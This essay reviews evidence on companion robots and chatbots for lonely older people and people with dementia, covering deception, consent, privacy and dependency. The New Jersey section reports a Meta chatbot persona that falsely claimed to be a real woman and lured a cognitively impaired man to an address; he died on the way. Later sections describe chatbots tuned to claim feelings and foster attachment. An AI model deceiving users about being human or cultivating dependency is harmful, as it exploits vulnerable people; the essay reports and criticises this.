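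Most of the harms on Sharkey and Sharkey's list are still predictions, and nobody has properly measured whether relatives visit less. Some of the harms also do not require deception. The woman in Osaka who worried about her robot throughout a two-month hospital stay may have known that it was a machine, so telling people the truth about a robot would not necessarily prevent that kind of attachment.

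### Kind lies, play and professional distance

Defenders of companion robots often point out that carers already deceive people with dementia for their own good. *The use of deception in dementia-care robots* (2023) describes such "therapeutic lies". If a resident asks where her dead mother is, a carer may reply that her mother is coming tomorrow, because the truth might make the resident grieve as if for the first time, and she might ask again an hour later. One Irish carer asked residents who believed a robot kitten was real whether it was comfortable in its basket, which is a very small deception by comparison.

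This defence is strongest when the resident already holds the belief and correcting it would hurt her. It is weaker when staff create the belief by telling her that the robot is a real cat. It can also excuse therapeutic lies that partly benefit the carers, such as those they tell to get residents to take their medication or to save time on explanations. Sharkey and Sharkey mention that doctors used to lie to dying patients out of kindness, a practice that is now uncommon.

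Others argue that many users are not deceived. Coeckelbergh (2017), in *How to describe and evaluate "deception" phenomena*, compares such technology to a magic show, in which the designer and the user create the illusion together. Rodogno (2016), in *Social robots, fiction, and sentimentality*, rejects Sparrow's charge that affection for a robot pet is sentimental. People who cry at a novel know the heroine does not exist, and a resident who strokes a robotic dog may be pretending in much the same way. Koh and colleagues cite studies in which some people with dementia wanted an emotional connection with a robot pet even though they knew it was not real.

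If the resident knows what the robot is, that seems to fully answer the charge of deception, but she may know in the morning and not in the evening. Sharkey and Sharkey think that people with cognitive limitations are less likely than others to recognise that the robot's behaviour is a performance. A carer who wants to rely on this defence therefore has to keep checking whether the resident still knows she is playing with a robot.

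Wachsmuth (2018), in *Robots Like Me*, questions whether caring must be genuine to do someone good. He points out that doctors and nurses learn to keep an emotional distance from their patients, and that nobody can observe another person's feelings directly. A robot that only behaves as if it cares may therefore be able to take part in care, under the supervision of human carers. He also quotes a geriatric nurse who said that robots "help when no one else is there to help."

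He is right that a kind manner can comfort people even without strong feeling behind it. But an emotionally distant nurse can also notice that a patient is unusually pale, understand why the patient is frightened and take responsibility if something goes wrong. Merely behaving as if one cares doesn't provide these parts of care. This matters less for a pet robot that nobody expects to do a nurse's job than for a talking device that seems to understand what it hears.

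Wachsmuth also suggests that deception is less of a worry if the people deceived do not seem affected by it. That evidence would be hard to interpret, because a successfully deceived person has no reason to complain. The nurse's remark also assumes that without the robot, the person would have nobody. Sparrow and Sparrow say that anyone who asks older people about robots must offer them real alternatives, such as human care for shorter periods. They propose deliberative polls, in which a representative group of older people would question roboticists and critics at length before voting.

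### What people say when asked

No survey discussed here meets that standard, but several give some idea of what people think. *Companion robots to mitigate loneliness among older adults* (Berridge, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) analyses the answers of 825 American adults from an online panel surveyed in June 2020. They were aged 25 to 88, with an average age of 64. The survey showed them pictures of two talking devices, one of them ElliQ, and asked them to imagine having dementia and say how comfortable they would be if their main carer let them believe that such a companion was a real human.

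Altogether, 69.3% of respondents said they would be uncomfortable with the deception, including 43.6% who would be very uncomfortable. When asked separately whether a talking companion would make them feel less lonely if they were lonely, 68.7% said probably or definitely not. Among those aged 65 and over, 73% were uncomfortable with the deception, compared with 64% of younger respondents, and 76% expected no relief from loneliness, compared with 58%.

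These answers are evidence against letting people think that a talking device is human, but they are less informative about robotic cats. Mistaking a machine for a person is a bigger error than mistaking it for a pet, and respondents might have answered differently if told that the belief would calm them. The panel was also unusual, with about 95% of respondents white and 42% holding at least a master's degree. People are often poor at predicting what they will enjoy, so the answers about loneliness show only what respondents expected a robot to do for them.

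Bradwell and colleagues found less concern among 67 visitors to an exhibition about intimacy. The visitors, whose average age was 28, handled Paro and three cheaper robots and then answered an open question about ethical concerns. Only 30% raised any. Seven mentioned reduced human contact and four mentioned deception, while 58% said they would buy a robot for an older relative.

Even the 30% includes a few comments about batteries, malfunctions and sturdiness, which the researchers regard as matters of performance. But one of these visitors worried about "emotional distress if the batteries ran out", which is as much about dependency as engineering. The way visitors were asked also affected their answers. When they rated a list of concerns from 1 to 7, unequal access to the robots came first, at 4.72. Deception scored 3.44 and reduced human contact 3.06, although more people had thought of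 human contact unprompted.

The exhibition visitors may have been less worried than the American panel because they had just stroked the robots, because the robots resembled animals, or because the visitors were much younger and were thinking about a relative rather than themselves. People may more readily accept a comforting illusion for their grandmother than for themselves, which would be a reason for caution about proxy consent. The two studies differ in too many ways to test this.

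Professionals disagree about the ethics of using these robots. One doctor told Wangmo and colleagues that it felt like deceiving people, while another interviewee saw no ethical problem as long as the patient was comfortable and the robot did not replace human carers. Only seven of the 22 Irish staff had used robot pets. Those seven were not worried that residents treated the pets as real, and some thought it did residents good. Their view deserves some weight because they had seen how residents reacted. But staff are not neutral judges, because a contented resident also makes a carer's work easier, as one interviewee said.

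Researchers have rarely put these questions to people with dementia. Deusdad found that most studies assume that they accept robots. In the American survey, 24% of respondents reported memory problems, and they were about as uncomfortable with deception as the other respondents. But they lived in the community and could complete an online questionnaire, so probably few were as impaired as a typical care home resident. Someone with severe dementia cannot take part in a deliberative poll, but she may be able to show whether she minds when a carer tells her that the cat is a robot.

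### Agreeing to what comes later

Even someone with full capacity cannot know, when she first accepts a robot, whether she will grow attached to it. In the long-term studies, a few people missed their robots for a month or more, and first impressions did not reliably predict who would. A person can agree to try the robot for a few weeks, knowing that it may have to go back, but she cannot meaningfully consent to a loss whose size nobody can predict. Researchers and care homes therefore need to ask for her consent again once she has lived with it.

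For a resident with dementia, this second decision may fall entirely to others. In some of the Irish homes, staff gradually withdrew robots from residents whose attachment had disrupted their daily routines, after discussing it with the care team. Such a resident would probably not assent to the withdrawal. If she protests, staff have to weigh her dissent against the disruption. They would give weight to her dissent if she refused the robot, so it would be inconsistent to ignore it when she wants to keep the robot.

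Consent to recording is even harder to show through behaviour. A resident in the Australian trial who said yes to the seal may not have understood that the research assistant was also filming her with a small handheld camera. In ordinary care, pet robots like those in the Irish interviews store no personal data, and the two interviewees who raised privacy soon dismissed the concern. But a talking device may need to record speech to answer. The robots in Osaka picked up the television, and could also have picked up a visiting neighbour who had not agreed to be recorded.

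In *Robot Betrayal*, Danaher distinguishes between a robot showing signs of feelings or abilities it lacks and a robot concealing abilities it has, and regards only the concealment as a betrayal. This helps explain why a talking robot that hides its recording differs from a robot seal like Paro that seems to enjoy being stroked. If a resident tells Paro her secrets because she thinks it loves her, it cannot repeat them. If she thinks the same of a talking robot that sends recordings to a company, strangers could hear things she would never have wanted them to know. Some new laws require companion chatbots to remind users that they are talking to a machine, but a reminder like this would stop protecting her once she forgot it.

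A daughter can agree to a companion robot's recording on behalf of her mother, who has dementia, but she cannot know what her mother will say when alone with the robot, and some of it may be about the daughter. The clinicians interviewed by Wangmo and colleagues wanted to limit data collection to what care requires and to give patients more control over who sees their data. It is hard to see why care would require keeping conversations with a robot meant only for company.

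## Talking companions for older people: trials and reported cases

Talking companions reply in words rather than the squeals or purrs of a pet robot. Those words can comfort a lonely person but can also mislead them. The risk of misleading someone depends on where the words come from. Some devices follow scripts and fixed rules, as RoBoHoN did in the Osaka removal study. Some read out messages that a person has just typed. Others generate replies with a large language model and can say things that nobody has written or checked.

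Reports often call all of these "AI". *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* (2026), a meta-analysis of eight studies with 611 people, even includes computerised cognitive training alongside companion robots and voice assistants. An average across such different products is little evidence of how well any one of them works. None of the eight studies lasted longer than 12 weeks.

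### Human replies through a robot

The best trial of a talking companion in people's own homes tested BOCCO emo, a small Japanese robot. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Digital Social Robots in Reducing Loneliness* (2025), Murayama and Takase randomised 73 lonely people aged 65 or over who lived alone in or near Tokyo. For four weeks, 36 had the robot and 37 had nothing. The 68 who finished had an average age of 82, and 94% were women. The researchers excluded anyone with cognitive or physical impairments, so the participants were far more capable than most care-home residents.

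When a participant spoke to the robot, it sent the recording to a trained operator, who wrote a sympathetic reply for the robot to read aloud. Operators worked in shifts around the clock. Relatives could also send messages from a smartphone, and the robot delivered programmed greetings, quizzes and reminders. Participants averaged 5.5 exchanges a day.

Loneliness, measured on a scale from 20 to 80, fell by 3.7 points in the robot group and 0.6 in the other group. The difference of 3.1 points (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 5.9) is statistically significant but small, at about 0.3 standard deviations. The whole interval lies below 7 points, the difference the researchers had planned the trial to detect. They considered a difference of that size meaningful and had taken the figure from the Auckland trial of the robotic seal Paro.

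Murayama and Takase suggest that Japanese people may suppress feelings of loneliness, or that people living at home respond less than those in institutions. A simpler possibility is that the Auckland estimate was too high. That trial had only 40 residents, and small trials that find a significant effect often exaggerate it.

People wrote BOCCO's replies, so the improvement in Tokyo cannot be credited to AI conversation. One woman of 90 said that talking with BOCCO was similar to communicating with a person. Murayama and Takase still expect the findings to apply to other social robots, because users of fully automatic ones describe similar experiences. But those descriptions don't establish that the robots have the same effects, and the researchers think the human replies may have helped.

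The comparison group had neither the robot nor contact with its operators, so the trial could not separate the effects of the two. Everyone also knew who had the robot. A fairer test of the robot would have the same operators telephone the comparison group, while testing the operators' effect would require giving that group the robot with only its programmed messages.

The trial measured contact with other people, which few studies of companion robots have done. Participants reported about 37 contacts a month with friends, neighbours and relatives, and this hardly changed in either group. The interval for the difference between the groups runs from 7.6 fewer contacts to 7.8 more, so the robot could still have reduced or increased contact by about a fifth. The questions did not cover contact with the robot's operators, who were available even at three in the morning. A welfare service that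 adopted BOCCO emo in this form would be paying for additional human company through the robot.

### Hyodol before and after ChatGPT

Hyodol is a soft South Korean doll that looks like a small child and talks like an affectionate grandchild. It asks about meals, mood and sleep, reminds owners to take their medicine, and plays songs and quizzes. Some owners knit clothes for it or tuck it in at night. Its speech traditionally followed fixed rules, and users complained that it could not hold a natural conversation.

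*Socially Assistive Robot Hyodol for Depressive Symptoms of Community-Dwelling Older Adults* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2025) followed 278 users of the robot in areas of South Korea with little medical care. Their average age was 81, and 93% lived alone. Over about six months, the average depression score fell from 6.7 to 5.1 out of 15, and the average loneliness score fell from 44.0 to 41.3 on the same scale as in the Tokyo trial. The number of users at high risk of depression fell from 92 to 51.

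These figures are encouraging, but the study had no control group. The first survey ran from December to March and the second from July to November, so participants may have felt better because winter was over. They also had home-care visits and remote mental-health sessions. The researchers selected people who wanted mental healthcare, and people often seek help when they are at their worst and would have improved somewhat anyway.

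Users who started the most free chats with Hyodol had the largest fall in depression scores, 4.7 points compared with 1.0 for those who started the fewest. Jung and colleagues think spontaneous conversation may be part of how the doll helps. But people whose mood was improving for other reasons may have felt more like talking. These two groups had only 21 and 22 people.

Psychiatric interviews identified 14 participants with significant depressive symptoms, and their depression and loneliness scores did not change significantly. The group was too small to rule out a benefit from Hyodol, since the results are compatible with anything from a large improvement to a slight worsening. But they don't support relying on the doll to treat depression, and Jung and colleagues recommend additional treatment for people with moderate or severe symptoms.

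Other results for Hyodol are also weak. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* describes a study that sorted users into three types by how they engaged with the doll. Loneliness and depression fell in some groups, but not significantly. In the earlier study that the Osaka researchers cited, depression had improved at three months, but the improvement had disappeared by six months.

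In *Mysterious cohabitation with socially assistive robots among three underserved groups*, Lee, Baek and Park (2026) connected the Hyodol doll to ChatGPT-3.5 and analysed eight months of conversation with 12 people: four older adults, four men aged 57 to 63 who lived alone, and four people with disabilities. The researchers chose people who already used the doll regularly, so the study cannot show how often people become attached to it.

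At first, users mostly gave the doll commands, such as to sing or turn up the volume. After a few months, they were greeting it, confiding in it and asking how it felt. One told it, "I feel lonely without you." Users rarely asked ChatGPT for information, and such requests made up less than 2% of coded conversation in every group.

Several of the middle-aged men talked to Hyodol a great deal, one of them averaging almost 20 exchanges a day, but were as lonely at the end as at the start, or lonelier. Lee and colleagues call this a "Robot Companionship Paradox" and suggest that a closer relationship with a robot can make people more aware of what they lack. A man whose life is getting worse may also talk to the doll more because he is lonely, and the men's conversations frequently contained self-criticism, pessimism about politics and complaints about technical faults. With four men and no comparison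 group, the study cannot distinguish between these explanations.

The study also doesn't settle whether people used the doll more over time. Lee and colleagues write in one place that use increased for everyone, but in another that some participants talked to the doll less by the eighth month. Monthly counts for each person would have been more useful here than the total of 13,403 conversation segments.

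Those segments also show how much a talking companion can record. A researcher checked the transcripts by listening to the original audio, which included expressions of despair and one man's request that the doll find him a girlfriend. The participants had agreed to take part in a study. In ordinary use, Hyodol's monitoring data go to users' guardians and local welfare centres, according to Jung and colleagues. This can get users help quickly, but an older woman who thinks she is talking to a grandchild may not expect her daughter to be told how she slept.

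A different Korean robot did better. *Effectiveness of AI Care Robots in Reducing Social Isolation, Loneliness, and Depression* (2026), the two-month controlled study of 60 people living alone, found benefits on all three measures. In interviews, users attributed the benefits to company, a restored daily routine and feeling better able to cope.

The routine may matter as much as the conversation, since a device that gets someone up for breakfast and medication could improve their mood even if it converses poorly. The term "AI care robot" also does not specify whether a language model produced the replies, so the result is weak evidence that talking with one helps.

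### ElliQ and the 95% figure

The most widely repeated claim about a talking companion comes from New York, where the state's Office for the Aging supplies older people with ElliQ, a tabletop device that starts conversations. In August 2023 the agency and the manufacturer announced the results in a release titled *NYSOFA's Rollout of AI Companion Robot ElliQ Shows 95% Reduction in Loneliness*.

The figure appears to come from a survey that the manufacturer described two weeks later. In *The Results Are In*, a post on the company's blog, Andruszkiewicz (2023) reports that 278 people who had used ElliQ for at least 30 days received a questionnaire and 173 completed it. Of the 173, 95.9% indicated that ElliQ had reduced their loneliness.

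In that figure, someone who feels slightly less lonely counts the same as someone whose loneliness has vanished, so it does not show a 95% reduction in loneliness. On the scale that the Tokyo and Korean researchers used, the average Hyodol user went from 44 to 41. A 95% reduction would have brought the score down to about 21, one point above the minimum.

Even the correct version is weak evidence. The company asked users whether its product had helped, and did not compare their loneliness before and after. People who gave up on ElliQ within a month were not eligible, and 105 of those who received the questionnaire did not complete it. The share who felt less lonely would be about 60% if none of those 105 did, and about 97% if all of them did. Respondents may also have wanted to be kind about a device that a public agency had given them.

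The blog post calls the respondents a "randomized group", which could make the survey sound like a randomised trial. Choosing users at random for a questionnaire helps the sample represent other users, but it does not create the group without ElliQ that a trial would need.

*CoBot-I-7 scale study finds that Intuition Robotics' ElliQ provides companionship* (Demaitre, 2024) describes research on ElliQ as having "randomized controls". But Elizabeth Broadbent, a health psychologist who co-wrote the research paper, told Demaitre that Intuition Robotics had mainly run the study itself and that a randomised controlled trial would be the next step. Of the users surveyed, 56% reported more connection with other people. Demaitre takes this to suggest that robots help people engage with each other, although nobody counted the users' visits or calls.

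A secondhand account by LeadingAge, an association of care providers for older people, also overstated the number of users. It reported that the first-year pilot had helped more than 800 New Yorkers, but in late September 2023, Fortune (2023) counted just over 300 who had received ElliQ, out of 834 planned. LeadingAge also cited more than 30 interactions a day as a sign of high engagement, but ElliQ starts many conversations, so the count may partly reflect how often its designers made it speak.

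Entrepreneur was still reporting a 95% reduction in loneliness in February 2026. That figure comes from a survey of an earlier ElliQ, published about five months before the manufacturer announced in January 2024 that it had built generative AI into ElliQ 3. It would therefore be weak evidence about the effects of a language model even if the survey had been a good one.

Baycrest has completed at least one randomised trial of ElliQ, *Effects of a Proactive Social Robot for Older Adults in Reducing Loneliness*. Its registry entry lists 54 participants aged 70 or over who lived alone, fewer than the 100 the researchers had hoped for. One group had ElliQ for eight weeks while the other waited, and then they swapped. The registry gives no results, and no controlled results for ElliQ appear to have been published by late 2026. Judging by the trial's ethics number, Baycrest planned it in 2018, so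 it too probably tested a version without a language model.

Its timetable would be useful for studying dependency. The researchers measured the first group's loneliness before giving them ElliQ. The group returned it after eight weeks and answered questions again about two months later. This could show whether people ended up lonelier than they had been at the start, which the Osaka removal study could not. However, the other group had ElliQ during those two months, so the first group could not be compared with people who had never had it.

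ElliQ may still help some people. Fortune interviewed a widow who had lost her husband of 65 years and seriously wondered whether she could have got through the following months without the device. When she fell and called out, ElliQ phoned a neighbour and then her daughter. Someone who relies on it this much could also be badly hurt if the state stopped paying for it.

### Language models in dementia care

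People who have tried a language-model robot tend to raise practical objections first. In *Large language model-supported companion robots for loneliness in older people* (2026), Satake and colleagues demonstrated such a robot to 17 older people in London focus groups and lent it for a week to eight outpatients in Osaka with mild cognitive impairment. Participants thought it could support lonely people, but they complained about slow replies, awkward turn-taking and shallow conversation. They also wanted control over what the robot did.

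Their ethical worries were about privacy, who would have access to such robots, and whether the robots would replace human contact. The London participants had not lived with the robot, so they were mostly judging an imagined future. The Osaka patients had lived with it for a week, which is too short to find out whether relatives visit less. The researchers also fitted the Osaka interviews into themes drawn from the larger London group, which could have hidden concerns particular to people with cognitive impairment.

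Privacy is a concern because a device that uses a commercial language model may send what its owner says to another company. Broadbent told Demaitre that researchers who use ChatGPT have to be careful about what data go back to the company, and that there is a trade-off between keeping information private and tailoring replies to the person.

When the researchers refined the robot with the language model GPT-4o, people found it quicker, more natural and easier to use, but their ratings of companionship hardly changed, according to the scoping review. This was a small study of early impressions, and a bond might take longer to form. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that each improvement in the language model will make the device more comforting or more likely to create dependency.

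Evidence from care homes is even more limited. The scoping review describes a feasibility study of an AI voice companion in long-term and post-acute care (for people recovering after a hospital stay). Of the 28 people enrolled, 23 completed the four-week follow-up. Depression and anxiety fell, especially among those with the worst symptoms at the start, but people with severe symptoms often improve somewhat over a month anyway. The study did not establish an effect on loneliness.

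In another project, 34 residents of two long-term care facilities looked at AI-generated pictures based on their own memories. Their mood improved in the short term, and nostalgia and social connection came up in interviews. The AI gave residents something to reminisce about but did not act as a companion. This use seems promising because a picture can start a conversation with a carer or neighbour, though a false detail could confuse someone whose memory is failing.

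*The Effects of Social Presence of Dementia-Prevention Chatbot on Isolation* (Lee, Hwang and Park, 2026) reports an eight-week experiment in which 110 older people who lived alone and did not yet need dementia care used a chatbot designed to prevent dementia. Those who felt more strongly that the chatbot was "present" were more resilient in their relationships with others, but they were not significantly less isolated.

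No randomised trial of a language-model companion for care-home residents or people with dementia appears to have been published by late 2026, but care homes are already trying such devices. *How AI and robots provide companionship for people with Alzheimer's* (Euronews, 2026) reports that French hospitals and care homes are testing conversational robots and an AI-powered voice. *How large is China's companion robot market?* (Li, Chen and Yu, 2026) describes a nursing home in Shenzhen where robots listen to residents' stories and reply with a summary of their feelings. The home's vice president told the reporters, who work for a Chinese state newspaper, that robots were becoming more important for companionship and psychological counselling.

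*Huggable integrated socially assistive robots* reports that care staff who considered Hyodol for long-term care hoped it would remind residents of the day's activities, calm them with music and answer some of their repeated questions. The staff acknowledged that it could not replace human care. Answering the same question repeatedly is tiring, but it also gives residents contact with a carer. If Hyodol takes over those answers, a trial should record whether staff use the time to sit with residents or whether residents just see them less.

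### A death in New Jersey

A person with cognitive impairment can also start chatting with a language model on an ordinary phone, without care staff to introduce it. Reuters reported in August 2025 on Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old man from New Jersey who had been cognitively impaired since a stroke. He had been messaging "Big sis Billie", a chatbot persona created by Facebook's owner, Meta, on Facebook. The chatbot flirted with him, repeatedly told him it was a real woman, and invited him to an address in New York.

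In March 2025 he packed a bag and set off to visit her, although his family tried to stop him. He fell near a car park while hurrying for a train in the dark, and injured his head and neck. He died three days later. The chat had displayed a notice that the messages were AI-generated, but the chatbot's messages soon pushed it off the screen.

One case can establish that something is possible. A chatbot falsely claimed to be human and gave a man a specific invitation. He could not see through either and acted on both. The connection is unusually direct because he was travelling to the city the chatbot had named. The case also shows that a notice at the top of a conversation can fail to protect someone, which a survey of healthy users might never reveal.

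This case cannot show how often such harm happens, because nobody has published how many people with cognitive impairment talk to such chatbots or how many of them come to harm. It also cannot show how much the chatbot added to the man's overall risk. People with cognitive impairment sometimes wander and fall without being invited anywhere, and human fraudsters lure some of them with false romances.

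The death is also poor evidence about dependency. Reuters' account shows that the man was deceived, but not that he had come to need the chatbot over months or would have grieved if he lost it. A chatbot can seriously harm someone before any lasting attachment forms.

The pet-robot case most like Wongbandue's is that of the Irish care-home resident who kept getting up to fetch milk for her robot. She too risked a fall because of a false belief, but her robot never asked for milk, and staff were there to stop her. Wongbandue's chatbot gave him a reason to leave home and an address to go to, and his family could not persuade him to stay.

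## Trials and panel studies of language-model companions

Most research on language-model companions involves students and members of online survey panels rather than people like Thongbue Wongbandue, who was 76 and cognitively impaired. These groups are easier to recruit and can report their chatbot use from their own phones. Some researchers run trials, usually lasting two to four weeks. Others run panel studies, surveying the same people repeatedly over months while they use chatbots as they like. The trials have found little harm on average, but in the panel studies heavy users of companions tend to be worse off.

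### Replika against word games

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 adults to chat with the companion app Replika or play New York Times word games, such as Wordle, for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Their ages ranged from 18 to 72 and averaged 34, about fifty years younger than a typical care-home resident with dementia. Participants also had to upload time-stamped screenshots to prove they had done the task, which few such residents could manage.

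Among the 155 people who finished, the groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or in social health, which covers satisfaction with friendships, community and support. But with fewer than 80 people in each group, the trial had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was about 0.45 standard deviations or more. It had only about an even chance of detecting an effect of 0.3, like the one in the Tokyo trial of a talking robot. Rare but serious harm is even harder to detect, since the true rate could be nearly 4% even if none of the 78 people who finished with Replika had been badly harmed.

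One difference was that, after a week, the Replika group wanted company, support or someone to talk to more than the word-game group did (1.95 against 1.46 on a scale from 1 to 5). The gap was similar after two weeks and had disappeared by day 21. Guingrich and Graziano describe this as a stronger desire to connect with other people, but participants were not asked whose company they wanted, and it could have been the chatbot's.

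People who saw Replika as more humanlike also thought it had affected their relationships more, mostly for the better. Their scores for social health did not change accordingly, so the effect may only have been their impression. The 31 more vulnerable Replika users, who were lonelier and had lower self-esteem and more mental health problems, reported similar effects on their relationships to the other 47.

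Four weeks after the trial, 65 people from each group answered a follow-up survey. Among them, 62% of the word-game players had kept playing after the trial, while 22% of the Replika users had kept using Replika. The word games were therefore more habit-forming, which is good evidence against the idea that almost anyone who tries a companion chatbot gets hooked.

But a habit is different from dependency. Someone may play Wordle every morning and hardly care if she misses a day. Six of the 65 Replika users were still chatting with it at the follow-up, but nobody tested how they would have felt about losing it. The participants also hadn't sought out a companion, and most people who are given one may have no use for it.

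### Minutes assigned and minutes chosen

Researchers at MIT and OpenAI ran the best-known trial, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). They studied 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks and sent more than 300,000 messages. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. There was no group without a chatbot. The researchers measured loneliness, contact with people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

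Their first report described a few small differences between these conditions, but in another abstract they say they found no significant effects. Either way, the kind of conversation and voice made little difference to the average person over a month. According to Guingrich and Graziano's summary, participants overall became slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less. Without a comparison group, it is impossible to tell whether ChatGPT contributed to either change.

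The trial's better-known result is that people who spent longer with ChatGPT were lonelier, socialised less, and showed more emotional dependence and problematic use. These associations were small. The researchers asked everyone to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day, but participants decided how much longer to continue, so this evidence is observational even though the trial was randomised. Someone who is already lonely, perhaps after quarrelling with her closest friend, may well talk to a chatbot all evening.

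### A chatbot, a fellow student or a diary

A chatbot may look better or worse depending on what people would otherwise be doing. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a trial with 296 first-semester university students. Every day for two weeks, they texted a randomly chosen fellow student, chatted with an AI "friend" designed to be as supportive as possible, or wrote one sentence in a journal. Li notes in *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot* that the researchers registered their plan in advance.

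In a trial that compared texting another person, talking to a chatbot and keeping a journal, only the students who texted a person became less lonely. Their loneliness fell by around 9%, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*, while the chatbot did no better than the journal. The chatbot did seem to ease negative mood, and the researchers caution that the trial does not show that chatbots harm people or make them lonelier.

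Li, who led the trial, suggests that the chatbot gave students no chance to offer support in return. UBC reports that students were more likely to respond in kind to a person than to the AI, which fits this explanation. Another possible explanation is that a fellow student could become a friend or a familiar face in a lecture. De Freitas (2026) adds in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* that the paired students had met briefly in person beforehand, and that it is unclear whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. The meeting is the more serious problem because it may have eased some students' loneliness by itself.

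De Freitas and three colleagues found more benefit in their own experiments. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026) reports that talking to a companion app relieved loneliness about as well as talking to a person, but these experiments measured how lonely people felt at that moment. Over a week of daily use, people felt better after each conversation, but the relief did not build up. Both sets of results could be right if a chatbot relieves loneliness briefly without changing how lonely someone is in general.

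De Freitas also describes a six-week study in which college students given a wellness-oriented companion became less lonely and felt more connected to their university than students without one. This was a weak test because the comparison group was given nothing instead.

### Warmer and colder chatbots

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested whether a chatbot's manner affects attachment. They made five versions of an open language model by varying the amount of a steering vector, a pattern of numbers added to or subtracted from the model's internal activity. Adding it produced a warm, joking chatbot that claimed to have feelings and experiences, and subtracting it produced a cold, formal one.

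The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to these versions and to emotional or political topics. Participants talked with their chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The table compares the versions that sought a relationship with those that avoided one.

| Outcome | Difference between relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding versions |
|---|---|
| How engaging it was, first session | 11 points higher out of 100 |
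| How engaging it was, twentieth session | 4 points higher |
| Feeling understood and connected | 10.3 points higher |
| Sadness when conversations ended | 6.0 points higher |
| Wish for AI companionship in future | 5.8 points higher |
| Emotional health after a month | 0.00 standard deviations (−0.05 to 0.05) |
| Social health after a month | 0.04 standard deviations (−0.02 to 0.10) |

The warmer chatbots produced more attachment but no detectable improvement in health. The confidence intervals are narrow enough that even a small average benefit or harm from the warmth is unlikely. Every randomised group had a chatbot, so the trial cannot show the effect of having one compared with having none.

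The moderately warm version was the most engaging and produced the strongest attachment, while the warmest put people off. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was already fairly close to the most effective level of warmth.

Over the month, the warmer chatbots became less appealing. Sadness at the end of conversations increased for all versions, mostly in the last week, when people were about to lose daily access. Kirk and colleagues compare this to addiction, in which people keep wanting something they enjoy less and less. They classified 23% of participants as showing this pattern, but about a quarter would have fallen into this group if each person's liking and wanting had drifted up or down at random.

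The comparison between randomised groups is better evidence. For every 23 people given a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one more person showed the pattern. When the warmer chatbot also discussed emotional topics, it was one more for every 11. These people may have been becoming dependent, but the trial did not follow them after they stopped having access to the chatbot, so it cannot show whether they had lasting distress.

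At the end, 44% of participants chose to say goodbye to the chatbot, although this took extra time. Their odds of doing so were twice those of a separate group who had talked to it only once. Those who said goodbye had also reported more sadness at the end of conversations (65.6 out of 100, against 35.9 for those who didn't), though some were probably just being polite.

### Following people who already use chatbots

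In a panel study, researchers can ask whether loneliness leads people to chatbots or chatbots make them lonely. A common method is a cross-lagged model, which uses the answers in one survey to predict those in the next. For surveys in January and April, a simple version is:

loneliness in April = *a* × loneliness in January + *b* × chatbot use in January

A second equation predicts chatbot use in April from the same two January answers. If *b* is positive, people who used the chatbot heavily in January were lonelier in April than their January loneliness would predict. This is more informative than a single survey, but something else may still have caused both the heavy use and the later loneliness. After a breakup in January, someone might turn to a chatbot at once and feel loneliest in April, when friends have stopped checking on her. *b* could then be positive even if the breakup, not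 the chatbot, caused her loneliness.

In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) followed more than 2,000 adults for a year. The participants lived in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia and answered four surveys, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*. The results depended on the measure of loneliness. On a single question about emotional isolation, increased social use of chatbots predicted increased loneliness. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict feeling less connected.

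Chatbots may make people feel more isolated before their wider social lives change. The single question may also have measured a passing mood, or one of several analyses may have given a positive result by chance. Folk and Dunn describe their analyses as exploratory and urge caution. PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* adds that all the findings rest on self-reports and that an observational study cannot show what caused what.

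The other main panel study followed people who had chosen an app often used for companionship. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI, where people talk to invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Those 439 were aged 18 to 66, with an average of 28.7. Around a quarter of them had stopped using the chatbots. Of the 331 who still used them, 217 described their use as companionship, up from 173 a year earlier.

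People who used the chatbots more intensively at the start tended to still do so a year later, when more intensive use was associated with lower wellbeing. Zhang and colleagues then used a mediation model, which divides an association into steps, to test whether less human contact could explain the link. More intensive chatbot use was associated with less time with people in person (−0.17 standard deviations), and more time with people was associated with higher wellbeing (about 0.14). Multiplying the two gives an indirect association of about −0.02.

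Reduced human contact explains only about a quarter of the association with lower wellbeing in Zhang and colleagues' results, although they conclude that it is the main explanation. The total association was −0.08, and −0.06 remained after they accounted for human contact. The remaining association was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.074).

The model also cannot show what came first. The researchers asked about human contact only in the second survey, with a single question, so all three measurements in the calculation came from that survey. Chatbots may have displaced friends, but someone could also have moved to a new city, lost touch with friends, become unhappy and then started chatting more. Intensive use at the start had no significant direct association with wellbeing a year later, once the model accounted for initial wellbeing and later chatbot use.

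Almost two-thirds of the original participants did not return, mostly because they had left the survey platform. Those who had been happier at the start or had used chatbots more intensively were less likely to return. Zhang and colleagues adjusted for these differences but acknowledge that this cannot remove all the bias.

In *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied Reddit posts by 3,451 active Replika users from the year before and the year after they first wrote in a Replika forum. They compared these with posts by similar people elsewhere on Reddit. After first writing in a Replika forum, the Replika users wrote more about other people, but their posts also contained more language associated with grief, loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts.

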